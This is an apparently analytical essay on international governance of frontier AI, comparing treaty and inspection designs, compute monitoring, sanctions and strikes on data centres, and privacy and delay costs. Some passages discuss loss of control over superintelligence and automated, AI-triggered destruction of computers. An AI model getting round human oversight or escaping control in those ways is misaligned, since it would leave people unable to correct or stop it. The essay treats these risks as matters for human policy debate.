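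Interviews have a similar weakness, because some people lie well. Baker and colleagues say better lie-detection technology might help but warn that governments could abuse it.

Intelligence agencies can investigate without the other country's permission, but their findings are harder for a third country to check, and an agency may withhold its evidence to protect a source. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that they were working on a bomb. The same clue would be useful under Plan A, where a well-known researcher who stopped publishing would attract attention. It would be much less useful under MIRI's draft, which forbids publication of the most dangerous research.

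### How soon could this be ready, and at what cost?

The lowest estimates come from people who support Plan A. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. For a $10 billion site, that is $10 million to $100 million. Alexander writes that the technology would take one to two years to prepare, and discloses that he recently recommended grants to organisations working on it.

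The cost seems affordable for governments and companies that already spend far more on data centres. The schedule is more doubtful, because most of the promising tests date from the past year and involve single chips or simulations. A system for rival governments would also have to withstand attacks by their intelligence agencies. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues said that several technical problems still required significant progress, and they gave no comparably short timetable.

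If engineers began a large effort to develop the devices today and took one to two years, they would finish between late 2027 and late 2028. The AI Futures Project forecast in November that superhuman AI researchers would arrive during 2027. Governments that wait for a signed treaty before funding the devices might therefore get them too late.

Countries could start with simpler measures. Scher and colleagues describe one possible sequence in which the United States and China would exchange confidential information every year about their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware and the locations and capacities of data centres. They would also notify each other before major training runs. At first, neither could fully check the other's declarations, but inspectors could later compare these declarations with what they found.

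### What if nobody acts on an alarm?

People would still have to decide what an alarm meant and whether to report it. A better sensor would not have prevented the delays after the Medicare breach, when OpenAI and then Australian officials were slow to pass on what they already knew.

*AI 2040* lists ways Plan A could fail even if the monitoring worked. Regulators might defer too much to the companies they oversee. Officials might underestimate a project's risks because they wanted it to succeed, or a leader might openly race ahead and dare other countries to respond. An agreement could at least settle in advance who receives an alarm, how quickly they must pass it on, and when inspectors may visit. Baker and colleagues also suggest borrowing a rule from nuclear non-proliferation that would let other countries presume a government had broken the agreement if it refused to cooperate with inspectors.

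## Who would decide, and how would rules be enforced?

Inspectors can report what a laboratory is doing, but someone else has to decide whether it may continue. The hardest cases may involve no cheating. In Plan A's 2031 dispute over continual learning, the Chinese company has broken no rule because none yet covers the method, and American and Chinese regulators disagree about whether to ban it. An institution that governed AI would have to make such rules quickly, while its most powerful members disagreed about the science, and then get those members to obey.

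Researchers have proposed several kinds of institution, which differ most in who makes new rules and what happens to countries that ignore them.

| Design | Members | Who makes a new rule | Main means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate modelled on the nuclear one | Potentially almost every state | A board of member governments | Referral to the UN Security Council |
| UN convention and agency | States that ratify the convention | Member states, under voting rules still to negotiate | Whatever the members agree on |
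| Single joint project | States that support one shared laboratory | The project's governing body | A ban on advanced AI everywhere else |
| Certification of jurisdictions | States that want to trade in AI | A board of states with and without leading laboratories, plus outside experts | Loss of markets and chips |
| US–China council (MIRI) | Potentially every state, but two sit on the council | The United States and China, by consensus | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |
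| Mutual oversight (Plan A) | The United States and China first, then other AI and chip powers | National regulators, after bargaining | Diplomatic pressure, then destruction of data centres |

### An inspectorate or a UN agency

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The IAEA answers to a board of 35 governments, which can rule against a country that objects. In 2006 the board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council.

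An AI board modelled on the IAEA would have trouble enforcing its decisions. As Trager, Harack and colleagues point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), the IAEA only refers violations to the Security Council, which may not act. China and the United States each have a veto there. An AI inspectorate would also need the power to decide whether a new system is too dangerous to build. Nuclear inspectors check a country's nuclear material against its declarations, but they don't make that decision about new reactor designs. If an AI board banned continual learning and China refused to comply, China could veto any Security Council penalty. Enforcement would work much better against countries without a veto.

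The Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future, favours a UN convention on AGI and a UN agency for it. In 2025 an expert panel chaired by its director, Jerome Glenn, recommended that the General Assembly consider both, along with a global observatory and a certification system. A convention could let members update its rules without unanimity. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most developing members can tighten existing limits for all members. With a similar clause, most countries could ban continual learning over China's objection. China might then leave the convention, or the clause might keep it from joining at all.

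The UN's existing AI bodies have no comparable powers. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise research in an annual report that informs policy without prescribing it. The Dialogue is a forum for governments, companies and other groups. Both deal only with non-military AI.

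In the 2031 quarrel, the panel could explain how continual learning affects safety testing. Chinese regulators might take the explanation more seriously from experts of many nationalities than from American officials. Countries with no leading laboratory could give their views on the risk at the Dialogue. But neither body can inspect a data centre, demand a company's records, make a binding rule or punish anyone.

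### One laboratory for everyone

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed giving one institution a monopoly on advanced AI. Its member states would support it jointly, ban advanced development everywhere else and share the benefits equitably. Companies could still make narrow AI systems. The paper does not address whether this ban is politically feasible.

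Others have called for a "CERN for AI". CERN is a European particle physics laboratory whose member states share its costs and each have one vote on its council. It has no authority to close other physics laboratories, so an AI project modeled on it would end a race only if governments also stopped competing projects.

Under the consortium, the Chinese company would have no right to do the research. The consortium's own scientists might still propose continual learning, but its members would then argue about it inside one organisation, where they would all see the same evidence and nobody would lose a commercial lead by waiting. However, a great power that lost the argument might leave, and its scientists would take home what they had learned. The members would need to agree in advance on voting rules and on who could hold a copy of the model's weights.

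They would also have to decide whether to include China. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares a project run by a group of countries with one led by the UN. The smaller project looks more feasible, would involve fewer concessions to authoritarian countries and would be less vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council. But it would have less legitimacy and be less likely to include China, which could lead to a race or a conflict. The essay still tentatively favours an international project. If China stayed out, the project would have no procedure for the 2031 quarrel, because the company would belong to a non-member.

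### Market access as a penalty

Trager and colleagues propose that national regulators continue to oversee AI companies, while an International AI Organization certifies whole jurisdictions. It would check whether each country's laws and regulators met minimum standards. Other countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop selling chips to those jurisdictions. The proposal is modeled on the international bodies for aviation and shipping, and on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Because domestic regulators would deal with the laboratories, foreign officials would see fewer of the laboratories' secrets.

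Countries often enforce sanctions poorly because each would rather let the others give up trade. Under this scheme, a country could lose its own certificate if its laws did not contain the required trade limits. Countries would therefore have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules, rather than to enforce them.

The scheme is a poor fit for the 2031 dispute, though. Trager and colleagues intend it for standards that countries already largely agree on, and the United States and China disagree about what the standard should be. If the board adopted a ban and China refused, the penalty might be too large to use. By 2031, AI may have helped make almost everything China exports, so a strict import ban would come close to a general embargo. The Financial Action Task Force has faced a similar problem. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not add Russia to its blacklist. A penalty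 that started with chips and AI services would be more credible.

The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a government that wanted continual learning badly enough could move the research to a military laboratory. Trager and colleagues expect military arms control to be slower and harder, and hope civilian rules can serve as a testing ground for it.

### A council of two

MIRI's draft treaty would put the United States and China in charge as the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. The council could act only by consensus. It would appoint the head of a technical body, which would keep the list of approved training methods. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

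When two countries have to agree, the most important rule is the one that applies if they don't. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a new training method would stay off the approved list until the technical body added it, and the United States could veto the addition. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP would also need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. If the two countries disagreed about continual learning, it would therefore remain illegal in all but small runs. The technical body could also prohibit research on continual learning. In an emergency, its head could immediately widen the class of prohibited research, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

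This settles the dispute in favour of caution, as long as both countries comply. If China went ahead anyway, the United States could file a complaint. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The council could then order more monitoring, make China give up hardware, or call for sanctions. But these decisions need consensus, and nothing in the draft's articles on the council or on disputes requires an accused member to abstain. Even a challenge inspection needs the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own laboratories.

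The draft's enforcement is therefore much stronger against all other countries. The other members have no veto, and the coalition would deny non-members advanced chips and the equipment to make them. A member that wants to leave must give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines. This might work for a middle power, but a great power leaving in order to race would hardly cooperate.

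### From sanctions to air strikes

Scher and colleagues set out an escalating series of responses to a project that seems to be heading for superintelligence. It starts with diplomacy, trade restrictions and economic sanctions, then moves to asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If these fail, or there is no time for them, a member state may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware.

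A state could attack without the council's permission if it had credible evidence and its action was necessary and proportionate. It would publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a regime. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action afterwards. An attacker that sat on the council could presumably block a finding against itself.

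Against a great power, this comes close to the threats of sabotage in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The treaty adds agreed limits on training, shared evidence and a public promise to stop. These should make an attack less likely to start a wider war. Scher and colleagues admit that no agreement can keep a country from doing what it considers necessary for its security. Their deadlines of hours and days are meant to give it a reason to wait for a ruling.

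### Plan A's missing procedure

Under Plan A, there is no global regulator, and each country regulates its own companies while every other country can see what those companies are doing. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials in constant contact, like the American and Soviet staffs who fought the Second World War together without trusting each other. In the scenario, governments would ban any training practice that "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considers unsafe.

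Under this arrangement, disagreement means the research continues. Only the Chinese regulator can order the company to stop, so the American president has to persuade or threaten Xi Jinping. In the scenario, this works. Kokotajlo describes the same case in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the longer version of the interview. He suggests that the United States could threaten tariffs or extra controls, or leave China off the guest list for the next Olympics. He expects that the more frightening a practice is, the less likely it is to go ahead.

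The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes in detail how governments would monitor each other's computers and how they could destroy them, but includes almost nothing on how they would settle a dispute before resorting to destruction. International agreements are supposed to narrow the room for bargaining. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, exists so that the stronger country does not simply win. The critic asks whether Plan A amounts to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Weighting votes by power also gives no assurance that decisions will be wise. A dispute procedure may be hard to agree on, since one that suits Washington will tend not to suit Beijing.

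One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen well. The author offered to adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed a workable one. The author argued that even without one, public research and the ability to destroy data centres would be a large improvement on the present, and countries could muddle through case by case.

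The critic answered that the lack of structure would stop countries from signing. A leader in Washington or Beijing would be giving a rival the power to cripple the country's economy, which would trade a diffuse, uncertain danger from AI for a definite one. The rival might use that power for reasons unrelated to AI. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could gain an advantage by provoking the destruction of both countries' computers. China might worry about an unstable American president.

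In this exchange, the critic makes the stronger case about whether countries would sign, but probably expects too much of procedures. The World Trade Organization's appeals body lost the ability to hear cases in December 2019, after the United States blocked new appointments. No voting rule can force a great power to accept a result it considers intolerable. A rule can still determine whether research continues during a dispute and how long each government must wait before escalating, but Plan A doesn't specify either.

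### Mutually assured compute destruction

If persuasion fails and the danger is great enough, Plan A relies on mutually assured compute destruction. The United States and China could each disable the data centres the other had built since the deal began, so neither could race using several years of new chips.

Kokotajlo would use two enforcement methods. The first is to make new chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a coded message from the rival country. The second is to put the new data centres in Mongolia and Canada. If the deal collapsed, Chinese troops could move on the American sites in Mongolia, and the American staff would presumably destroy the chips before the troops arrived, without anyone having to fire missiles at Virginia.

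Each country would expect to lose its own new data centres in return. Kokotajlo wants the cost to be high, because otherwise governments would threaten each other's computers over every trade dispute. But a high cost also makes the threat harder to believe. Suppose that a rival's project has a probability p of ending in disaster or conquest, which would cost the threatened country L. Destroying the data centres prevents this outcome with probability q, but costs the country C. It should go ahead only if

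p > C / (qL)

Suppose q is 0.8. If C is 4% of L in 2031, the country should act once it thinks the risk is above 5%. If its economy later depends so heavily on AI that C reaches 40% of L, it should act only above 50%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the threshold rises as AI becomes more useful, while AI also becomes more dangerous over the same years. In the continual learning case, Kokotajlo himself thinks the United States might not credibly threaten destruction.

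In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson describes three ways enforcement could fail. Other countries might need days to detect a violation, by which time the intelligence explosion could be over. They might then take too long to destroy the violator's machines, because the violator could have secretly disabled the shutdown codes and flown in troops. Davidson worries most that they would decide not to act, because the fear of retaliation that deters nuclear powers from launching would also deter countries from punishing a violation.

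Triggering the destruction also looks worse for China than for the United States. In Plan A's projections for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. Both keep reserves of chips that would survive the destruction, in proportion to what they had before the deal, so the United States holds 80% of the reserves and China holds 8%. By triggering the destruction, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. The countries would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

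A third power makes enforcement even harder. If Europe catches up, it might put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and some within reach of China. The United States could then no longer disable all of Europe's compute without China's help, and China and Europe could break the deal together.

Davidson suggests that AI systems might eventually carry out the destruction automatically when they detect a violation. That would prevent hesitation, but it would also remove the last chance for somebody to notice a false alarm. It seems unwise unless detection becomes far more reliable than anything engineers have tested so far.

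Kokotajlo accepts that a country might defy the others, betting that they won't carry out their threats. In his example, a new American president believes that the alignment problem is nearly solved and lets companies proceed, and the other governments are too unsure to wreck the world economy in response. He thinks this would still be better than today's race. Researchers would have had several more years, and the other governments' restraint would suggest that they did not consider the danger extreme, though they might be wrong. His greatest concern about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous.

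An American president might also struggle to carry out the deal. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario treats the president as able to command the whole country. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts would hear the companies' claims. The government took two Anthropic models off the market for eighteen days this year without a new law, but making the whole industry build in Mongolia, with a Chinese off switch in every chip, would need much more domestic support.

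### What would other countries get?

Most of these designs would give a country without a leading laboratory some protection and a share of the benefits, but little power over decisions. The imagined country of thirty million people, whose domestic ban could not stop a foreign laboratory, would do fairly well under certification. Trager and colleagues would reserve board seats for countries like it. The organisation could help spread safe AI technology and monitor companies for governments that lack the staff. In return, the country would have to pass the required laws and close its market to anyone without a certificate.

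MIRI's draft treaty offers members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Council members would pay the regular budget, so joining would cost other countries little. But the United States and China could amend the treaty by themselves, and their amendments would bind all members. Other countries could suggest changes, attend a review conference every three years, and join the council's discussions if invited. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because it reflects who has power over AI and keeps the number of decision-makers small enough to respond quickly.

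The treaty would have to cover Taiwan's chip factories, but Taiwan could not easily join alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement that includes the United States.

Plan A could give a few countries surprising influence. Mongolia, for example, has almost no AI industry, but if it hosted America's new data centres, it could demand money, part-ownership of the sites and the right to monitor how they were used. It would also be physically able to destroy them. Kokotajlo expects several governments to want this role, and says that if Canada refuses, another country can take its place. That competition would weaken each host's bargaining position. If the deal broke down, the first confrontation would take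 place on a host's territory.

Countries that host nothing would depend on the goodwill of the powers that negotiated the deal. A reader of the critique argues that those powers could always agree on a version of Plan A that excluded everyone else. For similar reasons, the critic doubts that China would accept a body in which democracies could outvote it, or that either power would give smaller countries the deciding vote.

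The United States and China might accept a more limited version, in which either could freeze a new training method everywhere for ninety days. Experts from countries without leading laboratories, approved in advance by both powers, would then decide whether to extend the freeze to a year. After that, it would end unless both powers agreed to make it permanent. In the 2031 quarrel, the United States would get time to test continual learning, and China would know that the freeze could not become permanent without its consent. Either country might abuse the procedure to hold back the other's companies, so the number of freezes would need a yearly limit. MIRI's draft similarly allows no more than twenty challenge inspections a year in any one country.

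## What dangers would global oversight create?

A ninety-day freeze on one training method gives nobody much power, but most plans for global oversight go further. They would let a group of governments inspect the world's data centres, forbid lines of research and, as a last resort, destroy another country's computers. Critics fear that the overseers would become tyrants or spy on everybody. They also object that delay would lead to deaths and economic losses, and that superintelligence may be the wrong thing to worry about. Rival national projects are dangerous too, so the case against oversight depends on whether it would be worse than they are.

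### Could the overseers become tyrants?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known argument for strong global governance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if anybody could have made them from household materials, but they happen to need rare materials and large factories.

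Bostrom thinks a world like ours would probably not survive a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. States cannot reliably prevent individuals from committing crimes that almost everyone condemns, or stop one another from racing and striking first. Among billions of people, somebody will also want to use the technology. A vulnerable world would therefore need extremely effective policing, which might mean watching everybody all the time, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. Bostrom leaves open whether our world is vulnerable, and he accepts that both remedies could help a despotic regime take power and keep it.

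In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan explains why a totalitarian world government might last. Past totalitarian states lost wars to other countries, or lost confidence in their own system when their people and leaders saw how much better others lived. A world government would have no neighbours to lose to or envy. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of one arising within the next thousand years and lasting for at least a thousand.

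None of the main AI plans would create a world government. MIRI's treaty would do the most to entrench its founders, since the United States and China could amend it without asking anyone else. A reader of one critique of Plan A argued more generally that any plan to spread power widely could be changed to keep the monitoring but drop the power-sharing. The governments in charge would gain from this change and could agree to it among themselves.

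Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to centrally control AI infrastructure, monitor training runs and track researchers. They think the present course is much worse, because a private company would probably build the first superintelligence with little public oversight. If the system stayed under control, between one and ten people might command it. The introduction to *AI 2040* has a similar forecast, in which a tiny group, or possibly one person, controls the world's only army of superintelligences for some months.

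What a usurper would gain depends on what the institution controls. Someone who captured a single joint laboratory would also get its superintelligence, while someone who captured MIRI's council would get inspectors, records of chips and researchers, and the legal authority to stop research. An oppressive government could use all of the council's powers, but it would still need soldiers and police willing to obey. Plan A falls between the two and becomes riskier as its capability ceiling rises. Its main protections are public research and having leading AI systems in several countries, but Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that these would not be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator.

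A permanent tyranny would also need a lasting agreement. In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the Plan A team estimated a chance of around 50% that the deal would dissolve or become significantly degraded before 2040. Oversight of this kind looks more likely to collapse than to last a thousand years, although governments might degrade the deal by removing its protections and keeping the rest. People who expect superintelligence soon have good reason to fear the winner of a race more than the inspectors. This reasoning does not apply to people who doubt that superintelligence is coming, because they think the winner would gain little and the inspectors would have their powers anyway.

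### Who could read what people ask an AI?

Governments could limit AI training without reading anyone's messages. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander compares Plan A's chip rules to American rules on medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies have to register and let inspectors in, which annoys doctors and patients but hasn't created a police state. He guesses that Plan A would raise the chip industry's regulatory burden from about the 50th percentile among American industries to about the 95th.

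Alexander also thinks laptops and phones could stay outside the system. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would require linking 5% to 10% of the world's laptops and phones. If production of consumer devices seemed likely to double, governments might tax the chips or require a design that cannot train AI.

Conversations with AI are harder to protect. In Plan A's story, AI does most of the economy's work, and nearly all of it would run in data centres where governments could tap the cables. The critic who objected to Plan A's lack of a dispute procedure also objected to its privacy rules. They would cap the computing power available for "zero data retention", under which a company keeps no copy of a customer's questions or the answers. By the critic's account, the caps are as follows:

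| Rule on keeping data | Worldwide cap (H100-equivalents) | Share of the total if all caps are full |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention for consumers | 100,000 | 0.0001% |
| "Probabilistic" zero data retention | 100 million | 0.1% |
| No promise of zero data retention | 100 billion | 99.9% |

The world has roughly 20 million H100-equivalents today, and the middle tier could hold five times that many. (Presumably "probabilistic" means that companies would keep a sample.) The caps would matter much more after years of growth. Even now, the fully private tier could hold only about 0.5% of the stock, and the critic says it would run only comparatively weak models.

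The critic's main objection is that nothing would make governments honour even these limits. Plan A has elaborate arrangements to keep countries in the deal, but for privacy it has "a hope, which is not a plan". China would badly want to know whether an American data centre was secretly training a model, but it would lose nothing if Washington read Americans' messages. Inspections that rely on rivals' suspicion of each other therefore do little to protect the privacy of either country's citizens.

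One of the scenario's authors replied that surveillance would be even worse if countries raced, because fewer companies and countries would have leading AI, and the public would know much less about how they trained and used it. A president who controlled a secret national project could misuse it without telling anyone. The author added that Plan A would still work if a much larger share of computing were private. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* also argues that the American government can already see inside data centres if it wants to, so taps would mainly let the public and other countries see what Washington sees. The critic thinks this understates the change. The government can now compel a company to hand over records when it has good reason to suspect wrongdoing, but with direct access to the hardware, officials wouldn't have to go through the company.

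Privacy is also shrinking without any treaty. Alexander recalls that OpenAI banned a user's account months before that user killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. About a dozen employees had reportedly debated alerting the authorities, but the company's leaders decided against it. According to Axios, Anthropic has announced that it will keep customers' data on its most capable models for 30 days because it considers this necessary for security. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews an alternative that looks for risks across several conversations while keeping the company's promise not to retain them.

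Alexander is persuasive about chips, but his comparison with medicines doesn't address the critic's point about messages. A pharmacist learns which pills somebody takes, whereas an AI adviser may learn about a customer's marriage, business and politics. A national race might well produce the same surveillance, but that is a reason to write stronger privacy rules into an agreement. Those rules would require little sacrifice if the author is right that Plan A would work with more private computing.

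Plan A would also ban new open-weight models after 2030. This would remove the simplest way to keep conversations with AI private, which is to run such a model on one's own servers, as a hospital or a medium-sized company can. Few people do this today, but the critic compares it to strong encryption, which protects everybody partly because enough people use it that using it isn't suspicious. Plan A's publication rule would partly compensate, because firms in several countries could offer equally good AI and compete on privacy. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government would pass the ban without the publication rule.

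MIRI's plan would intrude more on scientists than on ordinary users, who could keep their existing models. The critical essay *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* argues that restrictions on hardware are by far the most feasible to impose without overriding constitutional limits and individual rights. Restrictions on software and published research, it says, would require extensive surveillance and control of engineers. That seems right, and it means that the research restrictions in MIRI's treaty, which would keep its compute threshold from eroding, are also the part most dangerous to civil liberties.

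### What would delay cost?

If superintelligence could cure most diseases, delaying it would mean that some people die who might otherwise have lived. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is one of the few attempts to quantify this loss. He counts only the interests of people alive now, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since without it everyone alive will eventually die. He finds that under many assumptions even a high risk of catastrophe is worth accepting, and that the best course is often to advance quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before using it fully.

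He would accept such a high risk because superintelligence might greatly extend people's lives. Suppose a woman expects to live 40 more years, but 1,400 if superintelligence defeats ageing. Building it would raise her life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing her was below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). But this calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. She would lose much less from a delay, because she would probably still be alive when it ended.

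About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Let D be the length of the delay in years, f the fraction of those deaths that superintelligence would have prevented and existing AI would not, and r the amount by which the delay reduces the chance that everybody dies. Counting each death equally, the delay saves more of the people now alive than it costs if

r > 0.0075 × D × f

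If superintelligence would have prevented every death during a ten-year delay, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more than 7.5 percentage points. If superintelligence would have prevented a quarter of those deaths, the threshold is about 1.9 points. For a thirty-year halt, the thresholds are roughly 22.5 and 5.6 points.

Kokotajlo estimates the risk of losing control in a race at above 50% and the risk of catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%. If those estimates are right, the slowdown is easily justified. But if the risk of racing is only 5%, no delay can reduce it by 7.5 percentage points, so a ten-year wait might lose more lives than it saved. The formula also leaves out future generations. Including them would make extinction far worse than delay and strengthen the case for waiting.

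Much of the benefit of AI would continue under either plan, since even MIRI's treaty leaves existing models in use. Kokotajlo thinks that even AI frozen at today's level would change the world over twenty years about as much as the internet did. Plan A would let AI keep improving for years, and the economy would grow so fast that governments would cap growth at one doubling a year. MIRI's halt would have much greater drawbacks than Plan A. Scher and colleagues admit that it would give up beneficial capabilities and the American lead, and would hurt industry and financial markets.

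Delay might also limit what researchers learn about safety. Krier, who works at an AI company, argues that people have to develop a technology to understand it, and that pausing at GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have left the world far worse off. The Plan A team agrees about GPT-2 but would pause at a much higher level. MIRI's halt would deprive researchers of most of what they might learn from larger models.

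A race restricts research too. Companies hide their methods, and governments can classify work or bar foreigners from it, as the June directive did with Anthropic's own foreign staff. Plan A compares well with a race on academic freedom, because most scientists could read more about leading AI than they can today. MIRI's treaty does not, because some scientists could go to prison for publishing.

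### Would resilience be a better aim?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that people and organisations, more than model capabilities, will determine how fast AI changes society. They expect rapid technical progress and take automated AI research seriously, but they don't assume it ends in superintelligence. They point to a widening gap between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They want to reform institutions and prioritise resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

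Hospitals can be slow to adopt AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool that the software company Epic built to predict sepsis. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Because such failures are hard to foresee, organisations in high-stakes fields still mostly use decades-old methods.

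The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, summarises the essay's argument that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures to control a superintelligence will make things worse. They might, for instance, leave the world dependent on a few licensed companies that all share the same weakness. Resilience has no such drawback, and a country can build it without China's consent. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats resilience as a core part of competing successfully.

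Scher and colleagues at MIRI had replied to the general case for resilience a year earlier. They expect AI to help create some weapons that are cheap to use and almost impossible to defend against, possibly including biological ones. Where defence is possible, it may come too late. Governments and companies could eventually secure all critical computer systems, but AI may attack them first. A superintelligence might also invent kinds of attack that nobody has prepared for, such as new methods of psychological manipulation.

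Slow institutions make the problem of timing worse. A hospital needs budgets, approvals and tests before it can replace vulnerable software, but criminals can attack it without any of these. If a closed model can find the weakness today, attackers can download an equally good model in six months, and the hospital takes two years to fix its systems, it would be exposed for eighteen months. So although the evidence that organisations adopt AI slowly is reassuring about unemployment, it is also a reason to worry about their defences.

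Slow adoption also weakens the objection that a slowdown would delay AI's benefits. If organisations take decades to use what AI can already do, slowing frontier development would hold up few of those benefits, because most would have arrived late anyway. Critics of a slowdown can argue that institutions limit how quickly AI takes effect, or that each year of delay would lead to millions of deaths, but each claim weakens the other.

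Governments can pursue both resilience and oversight. Plan A spends some of its extra time and money on defences, and a country racing for superintelligence could also build defences, though it would have less time. In Kapoor and colleagues (2025), *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, people from both camps support independent audits, transparency from developers and more government capacity to track AI. They would also prevent AI from controlling critical systems on its own or improving itself without monitoring. The remaining dispute is over whether governments should hold back the most capable models before the danger is plain. Resilience is the better first investment if harms will be local and recoverable, but it isn't enough on its own if one uncontrolled system could disable the institutions that are supposed to recover.

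### Which safeguards have people proposed?

Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, control shared by several countries, and transparency. Kokotajlo would prefer full publication of research, but would accept several independent auditors who could check companies' answers against the underlying records. He also proposes an AI inspector that examines a person's data where it is stored, answers one lawful question, such as whether the person is a terrorist, and then deletes itself. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a jointly verified data centre to protect countries' secrets during inspections.

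Others would limit what any government could do with its share of control. According to Alexander, Plan A expects about ten companies in three to six countries to have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute by 2035, so no single government could censor every good model. The Plan A team would also let companies trade permits for compute, which leaves officials less room to favour particular firms. Each of these safeguards has a weak point:

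| Safeguard | Danger it addresses | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow powers under shared control | Capture of the institution | Members agree to widen the powers |
| Several independent auditors | Hidden loyalties and biases in AI | Companies or governments corrupt them |
| An AI inspector that answers one question | Mass surveillance | The government changes the question |
| A jointly verified data centre | Theft of secrets during inspections | It protects states more than citizens |
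| Leading AI in several countries | Censorship and monopoly | Governments make foreign companies block their citizens |
| Tradable compute permits | Political favouritism | Officials still decide how many permits exist |

Governments could drop most of these safeguards once the monitoring equipment was in place, so negotiators should make the safeguards a condition of switching it on. For example, a treaty could treat secretly keeping citizens' data as a violation and let the inspectors who count chips examine storage equipment too. Each government would then have to let foreigners check how it treated its own people, and China would probably refuse, as might the United States.

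## How close are governments to an agreement?

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to limit how capable its companies' AI can become, and neither has offered to let the other's inspectors into a data centre. In 2026 they agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, which is much less than the heads of two leading American laboratories had asked them to do.

### The appeals to slow down

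In June, Anthropic called for the world to have an option to slow or pause AI development. Employees of AI laboratories later issued their own public statement.

The argument grew much louder in September, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic in protest at what he considered reckless risks, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). A senior safety researcher at the company estimated a 10% chance that AI could "kill all humans" over the next decade.

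On 12 September, Dario Amodei published a letter asking the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit" for AI. At the least, he wanted both to promise not to use AI to develop biological weapons. He also repeated that the United States should not sell advanced chips to China. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US government to help arrange a coordinated slowdown and suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. Both men said they were slowing their own companies' work, though a company can reverse a voluntary slowdown at any time.

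Both governments rejected the idea on 14 September, as Forlini reports in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance. Trump also phoned Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, on stage and told the audience over speakerphone, "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress."

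### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

US and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. In September 2026 the two governments held what China's commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue within the bilateral trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Stan reports that the United States proposed an alert system at those talks for AI incidents that threaten national security.

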